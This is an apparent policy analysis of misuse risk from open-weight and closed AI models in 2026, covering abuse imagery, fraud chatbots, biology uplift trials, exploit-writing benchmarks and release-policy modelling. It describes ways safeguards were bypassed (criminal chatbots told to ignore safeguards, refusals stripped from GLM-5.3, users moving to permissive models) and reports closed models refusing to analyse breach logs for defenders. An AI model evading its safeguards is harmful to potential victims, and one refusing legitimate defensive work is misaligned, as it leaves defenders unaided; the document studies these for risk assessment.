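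Once an open model had crossed a biological capability threshold, that capability would stay available however old the model became. In biology, the date an open model first crosses the threshold therefore matters much more than later progress in frontier models.

### Abuse images made with old models

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. In October 2022 Runway, one of the companies behind it, published the weights of version 1.5 on Hugging Face. The model ran on an ordinary gaming computer, and its safety filter was a separate piece of software that users could switch off. Hobbyists built thousands of variants of the model.

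A month later Stability AI, another of the companies, released version 2.0, having filtered sexual images out of its training data. Many users disliked the results and kept using version 1.5.

In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, the public collection of image links that Stable Diffusion's training data came from, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked extra safeguards. Runway's page for version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after the model's release. By then many people had the file, and other users uploaded copies to the same site.

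*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 University of Oxford study, found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of open image models that people had built to make deepfakes, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 variants the study examined closely, 96% targeted women, including Instagram users without large followings. Some of these variants used Stable Diffusion and others used Flux, a newer open model. Civitai's rules ostensibly banned such material, but the study found loopholes and weak enforcement.

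The latest figures on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the legal definition of such material. That was 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

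Over a longer period, the counts have risen less steadily. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity found 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, a rise of 14%. But the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). If the two announcements count the same way, still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before this year's surge. The totals depend partly on where analysts look and where offenders post, so a jump over six months doesn't prove that the tools improved.

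The rise in videos is too large to explain that way. Image models could make realistic stills for years before realistic video became common in 2025, so pictures and videos need separate forecasts, even though the offenders and victims may be the same. The IWF placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category.

A British service that helps children get intimate images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

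Nobody can recall the base models, so lawmakers have targeted the versions made for abuse. The UK has made it illegal to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries a prison sentence of up to five years. This matches the fifth step of Kapoor and colleagues' analysis, where they found that action against specially made versions was feasible and justified.

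### Fraud and criminal chatbots

In mid-2023 an anonymous seller began advertising WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that would refuse no request. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was far behind the frontier. The security firm SlashNext asked it to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result persuasive. The test showed that WormGPT could write one convincing email, but not that the email would have brought in any money.

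Advertisements for a rival, FraudGPT, soon promised hacking tools as well. These advertisements are weak evidence of what the products could do, because the sellers are criminals and their customers can't easily complain to a regulator. Kapoor and colleagues found similar advertisements for tools that search for software flaws and couldn't tell whether the tools used open models. In 2025 another security firm, Cato Networks, examined two newer products sold under the WormGPT name. One appeared to use Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other xAI's hosted Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. Because criminal chatbots may run on hosted models, counting them is a poor way to measure the misuse of open weights.

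In a better documented case, which involved hosted models, Anthropic found that a China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 of these personas. At least 25,000 users talked to them and had to buy coins to keep chatting. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and it stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

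The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, because users trusted the apps more when someone appeared live. About a quarter of the profiles were real people, and a smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to send. So the studio fully automated the part of the fraud that needed only fluent text and used people for tasks the models couldn't do.

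Current open models can easily handle friendly conversation, so a similar studio could probably generate the text on its own servers, out of reach of Anthropic's bans. It would still have to get past app stores and payment companies, as this one did by hiding features during app review. Fraud is therefore a fixed-level harm when it comes to writing the messages, but the later steps are a contest between fraudsters and defenders. Email filters and payment checks work just as well whether a person, an old model or a new one wrote the message. A forecaster can assume convincing text is already available and should watch for cheap live video, which would remove the need for the hired staff.

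### Whether models help novices in biology

The best models now do better than many experts on written tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that one frontier model correctly answered 43.8% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, compared with 22.1% for experts. The review also warns that overlap between test questions and training data can inflate such scores. For assessing misuse, it is more useful to ask what a person can do with a model that they couldn't do without one.

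Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied this on computers in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and let some use leading models from 2025, while the others had only the internet. The novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

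The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Some novices evidently overruled good answers or didn't know what to ask. A person who learns to use the models better could therefore gain more than this study measured.

The results in a real laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used a harmless virus and gave the participants goals but no instructions. Half could use the leading models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had the internet but no AI.

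| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was larger (80% against 63%) and significant. The group with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

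Participants' records suggest why the written scores didn't carry over. The models explained routine procedures well but often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices couldn't spot the errors. People with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

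The trial can't establish that AI doesn't help novices, although it is often summed up that way. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues say their result should not serve as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer mistakes and users are becoming more skilled. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

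A forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, objects that novices are the wrong people to study. Trained biologists can recognise a bad answer and already have the practical skills, so models may make them dangerous first. Neither study compared trained biologists with and without a model, but the objection fits the results, because a biologist wouldn't have the novices' main handicaps in the laboratory.

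### How open models compare in biology

The lag for biology has not been measured. The closest comparison is OpenAI's August 2025 testing of its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge and troubleshooting, which already showed a small gap. According to Zhang's paper on adversary profiles, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

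General ability is another rough guide. GPT-5 came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was under way, and eight months later CAISI found an open model that was about as capable overall. If ability in biology tracks general ability, anyone who can run a large open model can now get the help that novices received in the trial. In that case, the trial gives some reassurance about novices using current open models, but not about experts or the next generation of models.

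A modest improvement can still matter when the possible harm is very large:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If models raised the chance of success 1.4-fold and led twice as many people to try, the expected harm would rise 2.8-fold. Neither study measured whether models lead more people to try.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents carry out biology tasks, suggests giving only accredited researchers access to some of the most sensitive abilities, which is possible only on a hosted service. It also recommends stronger screening by the companies that make DNA to order. Screening works regardless of which model a customer has used, including an old one on a private machine.

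### What Anthropic saw because it hosted the model

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

The first began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks, the platform was sending more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

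In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after its retirement, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had put lighter safeguards on its older models because tests showed they could offer little help with dangerous research. It judged that the researcher had received mainly clerical help. In this biology case, unlike with abuse images, an older model was less useful for harm.

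The newest models could do more. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It did this for one of more than a dozen customers sharing a reseller's account. The filters allowed the drafting because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases were selected as the most notable, so we can't tell from them how common such work is. But they show that scientists doing sensitive research want leading closed models enough to evade bans, and that a filter judging one request at a time can't reliably tell vaccine research from weapons research.

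### Misuse that leaves no provider records

CBS News points out that Anthropic could report all this partly because the requests ran through its own systems. A developer can't see requests made to an open-weight model on a private machine. Even hosted use can be hard to see. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that kept no record of its users' text.

Anthropic's report mentions a few examples of work that the company could not observe. A Chinese researcher building software for electronic warfare used a model on an internal network alongside Claude. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had already built a set of simulation tools that no longer depended on Claude. After Anthropic banned these users, it could no longer observe their projects, which may have continued.

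Counts of known cases therefore can't show whether open or closed models do more harm. Suppose people misuse each type 100 times and a provider detects 60% of the misuse on its servers. The records would contain 60 cases for closed models and none for open ones. They would look much the same if most misuse involved open models.

Some harms can be detected whichever model the offender used, because analysts find abuse images online and victims report fraud. In biology, the first outside evidence could be an outbreak, and even then investigators might not learn whether a model had contributed. A forecast for biology has to rest on repeated tests of what the strongest open models can do, because the public record would look the same whether people were secretly trying to use them for harm or nobody was trying.

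## Testing the forecast on cyberattack capability in 2026

Forecasts about AI hacking can already be compared with events, unlike those about biology. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a large jump in AI hacking ability and warned that it would spread. An open-weight model came close to the same level in August, and in October a series of serious software flaws started a public argument about whether the warning had come true.

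### What Anthropic restricted, and why

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It shared the model with eleven organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, offering up to $100 million of free use, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic predicted in the announcement that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe".

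A software attack takes two skills, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the second skill as a main reason for the restriction on Mythos Preview. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into exploits and link those exploits into a complete attack.

The jump in exploit writing was clear. On its cyber index, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

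The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded, and found that April's count was 142% above the 2025 average and May's was 262% above it. But spending on searches rose sharply at the same time, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of these flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

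Anthropic may also have had a practical reason to wait. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company lacked the computing capacity to serve the model widely.

The UK AI Security Institute found that open models lagged frontier models in hacking by six to ten months during 2025. In April 2026, that lag was the best guide to how long the ability would take to spread. It suggested that an open equivalent would appear between October 2026 and February 2027, if the lag stayed the same after such a large jump.

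### Why small open models could find the same flaws

Within weeks, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that Mythos Preview was unique. It gave other models the relevant pieces of code for flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight models tested detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a single graphics card. Results were mixed on a flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole attack in one attempt and proposed essentially the real fix, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe.

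This was easier than what Mythos Preview had done. AISLE had already picked out the right code, whereas a model working unaided has to search an entire operating system. Each piece of code also contained a real flaw, so a model that labelled everything as flawed would have got a perfect score. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, later tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only gpt-oss-120b reliably classified it as safe. Three of the others, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, reported a flaw that wasn't there every time.

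False alarms like these make a large search impractical. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all 10 and half of the sound ones produces 5,005 warnings, of which only about one in 500 is real. If a person needs an hour to check each warning, finding the 10 flaws takes about two and a half years of full-time work.

The ability to write exploits is dangerous, but it also helps defenders, because a model can confirm that a flaw it reports is real by writing a working exploit for it. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms.

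Fort argues that many cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look, provided good software tests and sorts the results. In April, open models could already recognise some serious flaws when shown the right code, but that was weak evidence that they could find and exploit those flaws by themselves.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, and reported that two security companies had found it level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. It was much weaker at writing exploits. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards fully exploiting known flaws in Chrome.

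On August 14, less than two months after GLM-5.2 came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of tasks instead of training a new model from scratch. Some tasks rewarded the model for finding software flaws, and its ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai had intended. The model's page, *GLM-5.3*, states that its cyber ability developed "faster than we expected".

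Forecasters could therefore be badly wrong if they assume that each new level requires months of training a new base model. Once a developer publishes a strong base model, anyone with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks can try to improve it in the same way.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

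The partners' two-week head start wasn't long enough to repair much software. Responding to two flaws in the programming language PHP later took two months, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Better refusals didn't help much either, since removing most of them took Anthropic only about 2,200 hours of chip time and $4,400, according to @IT's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The altered model did as well as the original on science tests and only a few per cent worse on some hacking tests.

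Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 160 GB. A programmer writing at jyn.dev in September pointed out that they would fit in the memory of a desktop Apple computer costing about $9,500, which is less than a third of the price of the graphics cards needed for GLM-5.2.

### Whether GLM-5.3 reached the Mythos level

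Nathan Lambert of Interconnects says GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold set by Mythos "by all measures". *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, it released the weights around August 28. Six to seven months before that is late January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

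The individual tests explain much of the disagreement.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits for Chrome flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking control of other programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% |
| Long, multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios completed at least once | 29.2% of all runs completed |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's tests, as reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) and by @IT. The difference on Chrome is small enough to be due to chance. The second test had too few successes to separate the two models, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had already found that GLM-5.3's ability to automate exploits was similar to that of Mythos.

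The third row uses a test by Irregular, and its two figures measure different things. GLM-5.3's figure counts a scenario as solved if any attempt succeeded, while Mythos Preview's is an average over all attempts. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, GLM-5.3's average is at most 23% and probably much lower. Help Net Security reports that Irregular compared GLM-5.3's results to a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models have completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

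GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but not at carrying out long attacks. Epoch AI's index combines both kinds of test, which would pull GLM-5.3's overall score down to an earlier level. Lambert is wrong about "all measures" but largely right about exploit writing, the skill that most worried Anthropic. The lag in exploit writing was about 4.7 months, from April 7 to August 28. An April forecast based on the 2025 lag would have been at least five weeks too late.

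By then, closed models had improved. In Z.ai's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. The programmer at jyn.dev lists GPT-6 Astra at 100%. Defenders with access to those models still had an advantage over someone using GLM-5.3, as long as they could repair flaws and distribute the fixes in time.

### What Epoch AI's Firefox test showed

Software makers often publish a fix before users receive it, and this delay is called the patch gap. Firefox's code is public, for example, so anyone can see a security fix while Mozilla, the browser's developer, is still preparing the update that contains it. An attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version.

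In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to attack Firefox. They gave the model details of a particular Firefox version and access to the public code changes made after its release. GLM-5.3 had to pick out the security fixes and build a complete attack that would read a file from a user's computer as soon as the user opened a web page.

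It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Epoch AI ran the attacks in a controlled environment. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

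The published fixes alone were not enough. In every attack, the model also found and used the same undisclosed flaw to escape the part of the browser that isolates web pages. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, two days before the study came out. The six successes are weaker evidence than six separate discoveries would be, because one repair removed a necessary part of every attack. But if the same model keeps finding the same flaw, a defender who runs it first can repair that flaw before an attacker uses it.

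A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. But in Anthropic's tests, the open model GLM-5.3-Flash linked two publicly known Chrome flaws into a working exploit, which took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. The results differ so much partly because the tasks differed, and the cost of one successful exploit is a poor guide to the cost of attacking another target.

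Anthropic tested its own models on the patch gap in June. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes in about 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 built two and Opus 4.6 built one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. The first exploit took less than an hour, and the fix it was built from became public 18 days before users received it. Anthropic counted exploits per fix, while Epoch AI counted complete attacks per browser version, so their success rates can't be compared directly. But by October a downloadable model could do a form of the work that had helped justify the restriction in April.

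The price of a new ability usually falls, but attacking a current version of Firefox could become more expensive if Mozilla improves its defences faster than models improve.

### What defenders gained

Firefox is also the best-documented example of what early access achieved. A scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in total in April 2026, compared with 31 in April 2025.

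Only three of the 271 got their own entries in the public catalogue of flaws, and Buntz describes the rest as less serious problems or extra precautions. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) makes the flaws look more serious. Its examples include 15- and 20-year-old bugs and several that Mozilla rated as highly severe. It credits both the models and better methods of directing and filtering their work. The count therefore measures how much repair work Mozilla did, but not how many attacks it prevented or how much of the improvement came from Mythos Preview alone.

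Mozilla wrote in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Epoch AI's test six months later is a reason for caution, since GLM-5.3 repeatedly found a serious flaw that remained after the April fixes. Each published fix also gives attackers a hint they can use against people who haven't installed it. According to Thomas, in *Firefox*, Mozilla said on October 29 that it would try to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at the same time. An attacker who learns one part of an attack from a fix would then have less help finding the next part.

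Open models have helped defenders too. James (2026) reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models had refused to analyse the records. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for less than four weeks when the break-in happened.

Records of an attack contain the attacker's own commands, which makes such refusals likely. A closed developer could avoid them by approving trusted investigators in advance, but an organisation that applies only after a break-in may lose valuable time. One case can't show how often closed models refuse to help defenders, but it illustrates a benefit of open weights that a count of attacks would miss.

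### What "Black October" was

Between October 16 and 23, five major security problems became public. People on social media called the period "Black October", and the name soon came to stand for the arrival of AI-driven cyberattacks. The table summarises the five cases using *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a report by the security company Hacktron. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

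| Problem | Repaired or contained | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, which runs many websites | October 21 | Widespread attempts, few confirmed successes |
| A flaw in Google's Brotli data-compression software | October 21 | Listed by CISA as exploited, with few details |
| Four flaws in the Plex media server | Early August | Confirmed, including hidden cryptocurrency mining |
| A flaw in the GitLab software-development platform | October 21 | None reported |
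| Eight compromised keys at eMudhra, which issues website certificates | October 17 | None confirmed |

Several of these cases were discoveries of flaws, with little or no evidence of damage. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* cautions that a rise in reported flaws doesn't mean successful attacks rose at the same rate. Plex had released its fixes more than two months before the other cases came to light, so its users' main problem was installing them.

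AI's documented role in the PHP case was limited to finding and reporting the flaws. The security company Calif found one with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to Sundararajan in *Black October*, Google's security company Wiz independently found both using in-house models. Details then leaked before the fix was ready. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, reported that attempts eventually rose from thousands before the leak to millions.

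Some attackers may have known even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempt on one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the official disclosure, and couldn't explain how the attacker had got the details. The most serious confirmed campaign combined the PHP flaws with another flaw to take over 24 firewalls in four countries. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream Research, the firm that uncovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

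None of this shows that an open-weight model was involved, and Hacktron's own experiment gives some reason to doubt it. An exploit for the PHP flaws usually has to be adjusted for each target. Frontier models did this in hours, while the open models Hacktron tested failed. But a more skilled operator might have got better results from the open models, so the experiment doesn't rule out their use in the real attacks.

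The flaws caused disruption even where no attack succeeded. IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert* reports that some government agencies took websites offline while they checked their systems. Owners of older systems had more work because PHP 8.1 and earlier got no official new release. The PHP project published only basic source code fixes for three of those versions, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

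### Whether an open Mythos "would've been fine"

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert suggested that an open-weight release of Mythos in April "would've been fine". He argued that GLM-5.3 was equally capable and had been public for over a month, yet little had visibly changed. He accepted that an accidental release of Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but thought it would have sped up an existing trend without creating a new kind of danger.

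His argument has two weaknesses, apart from the gap in long attacks. One is that by late August, defenders had spent nearly five months making repairs with Mythos Preview and other strong models. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had it before most of that work was done. The calm after GLM-5.3's release is therefore limited evidence about what would have happened in April.

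The other weakness is that a month is a short time to look for harm. Criminals need time to learn how to use a new model, choose targets and carry out an attack, and victims may take months to notice. Even then, they may not be able to tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

Lambert's strongest point is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Even with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, an attacker would have to set up a harmful website and get people to visit it. Organisations can also limit the damage from a successful exploit by monitoring their systems and keeping backups. These obstacles help explain why abilities that look alarming in a test can take time to cause widespread harm.

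Critics objected that AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) answered on October 30 with examples. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" because attackers would have new exploits for almost all software, a warning Lambert considered more reasonable.

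Lambert said he still largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He acknowledged that he isn't a cybersecurity expert and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a new period of instability. Although he conceded the cost to defenders, he didn't accept that open models had caused a disaster.

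The programmer at jyn.dev is more alarmed and thinks that attackers are improving faster than defenders and that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. Repairing critical systems can require an in-person visit or a carefully staged update, and a repaired operating system doesn't help a power company still running a version from 2012. The Plex case supports this concern about slow updates, but the attacks known so far don't show that open models have put attackers ahead overall.

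### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | When made | Position by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities like those of Mythos will spread before long (Anthropic) | April | Largely correct for exploit writing, not yet for long attacks |
| The remaining gap in exploit writing will probably close (AISLE and Vidoc, another security company) | April | Largely correct |
| Mythos would be a disaster in criminal hands (Wiblin) | April | Untested, since no leak of Mythos is known |
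| Current open models will not cripple essential systems (Lambert) | October | Consistent with events so far, but recent |
| An open GLM model will probably match GPT-6 Astra within a year (jyn.dev) | September | Not due until September 2027 |

The lag for exploit writing fell within the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July, though the institute had warned that this range might not hold after a jump in capability. The lag may be greater for long attacks. Published tests of GLM-5.3 still showed it well behind on these at the end of October, almost seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

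None of the forecasts in the table covered what happened with PHP, where defenders using closed models found dangerous flaws and attackers learned of them before a repair was ready. That could happen again even if open models improve no further. Defenders preparing for AI-driven attacks therefore also have to plan for large numbers of urgent repairs, including some for flaws that attackers will learn about before the repair is ready.

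Attribution remains the largest gap. In August Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but such agents can run on either open or closed models. Nobody has publicly established who made the early PHP attempt that Amazon recorded, or whether a model wrote the exploit used on the 24 firewalls. If the attackers ran a downloaded model, no provider has records that could settle these questions.

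## Choosing between releasing, delaying and withholding a model

In 2026 Anthropic and Z.ai each gave selected defenders early access to a powerful hacking model, but only Z.ai then published the weights, about two weeks later. People usually argue for withholding a model because it slows attackers down while defenders prepare, but that argument fails if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere and defenders can't.

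### Commey's four policies and three groups

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this problem into a welfare model, a calculation that adds up the benefits of a decision to society and subtracts the harms. The developer in it already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and can choose between four policies:

- controlled access, where the developer hosts the model and keeps the weights private
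- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model immediately and the developer publishes the weights later
- immediate open release with safeguards, such as trained refusals
- immediate open release with minimal restrictions

The decision affects three groups. If the developer withholds the model, skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might instead steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy resold access or download a rival's open model. Casual misusers mostly use whatever model is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate people who maintain software and protect organisations, often with little money.

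Nobody knows when a group will find a substitute, so Commey treats the waiting time as random. Each group has a rate λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years. The illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates are added together, so an adversary with a rate of 0.60 for theft and 0.35 for distillation would have a combined rate of 0.95.

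### What release adds after one year

The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(-λt). If access to the model is worth q units of useful capability to the group, immediate release adds on average:

gain from release = q · e^(-λt)

The table shows the result after one year, assuming that the model is equally useful to everyone and that casual misusers would never have found a substitute.

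| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50q |
| Casual misusers | 0 | 0% | q |

Releasing the model helps defenders more than skilled attackers because more defenders would otherwise still be waiting for access. Withholding the model would therefore have delayed defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

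### Why this does not settle the choice

The model may be more useful for attack than for defence, and at these rates skilled adversaries gain more than defenders if it is at least 29% more useful to them. The rates could also be the other way round. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, and release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders. That might describe a terrorist group with few contacts facing government laboratories that can easily get access to closed models.

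Casual misusers gain the most per person, but each may do much less damage. Suppose a unit of capability prevents one unit of harm when a defender has it, causes one unit when a skilled adversary has it, and causes a tenth of a unit when a casual misuser has it. With q set to 1, release prevents 0.50 units of harm and causes 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49. Even a small extra loss from being unable to recall the weights would make release do more harm than good.

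Commey's full comparison also counts the wider benefits of access, such as privacy and competition. With the illustrative values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access ranks third and minimally restricted release last. Safeguards help in this calculation even though skilled adversaries remove them, because Commey assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse and make the model only 13% less useful to defenders. The best window is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation.

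Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs to see how much the best policy depends on them. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. For example, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3% with a wider range of inputs and fell to 7.7% with a narrower one.

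Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It became less attractive when adversaries switched to substitutes faster. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model therefore needs to know how many people would misuse it only if it were easy to get, which nobody has measured.

### The value of a head start

A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Having the model early is not enough, because a software fix protects nobody until it is installed. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, Commey's Proposition 5 gives:

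chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

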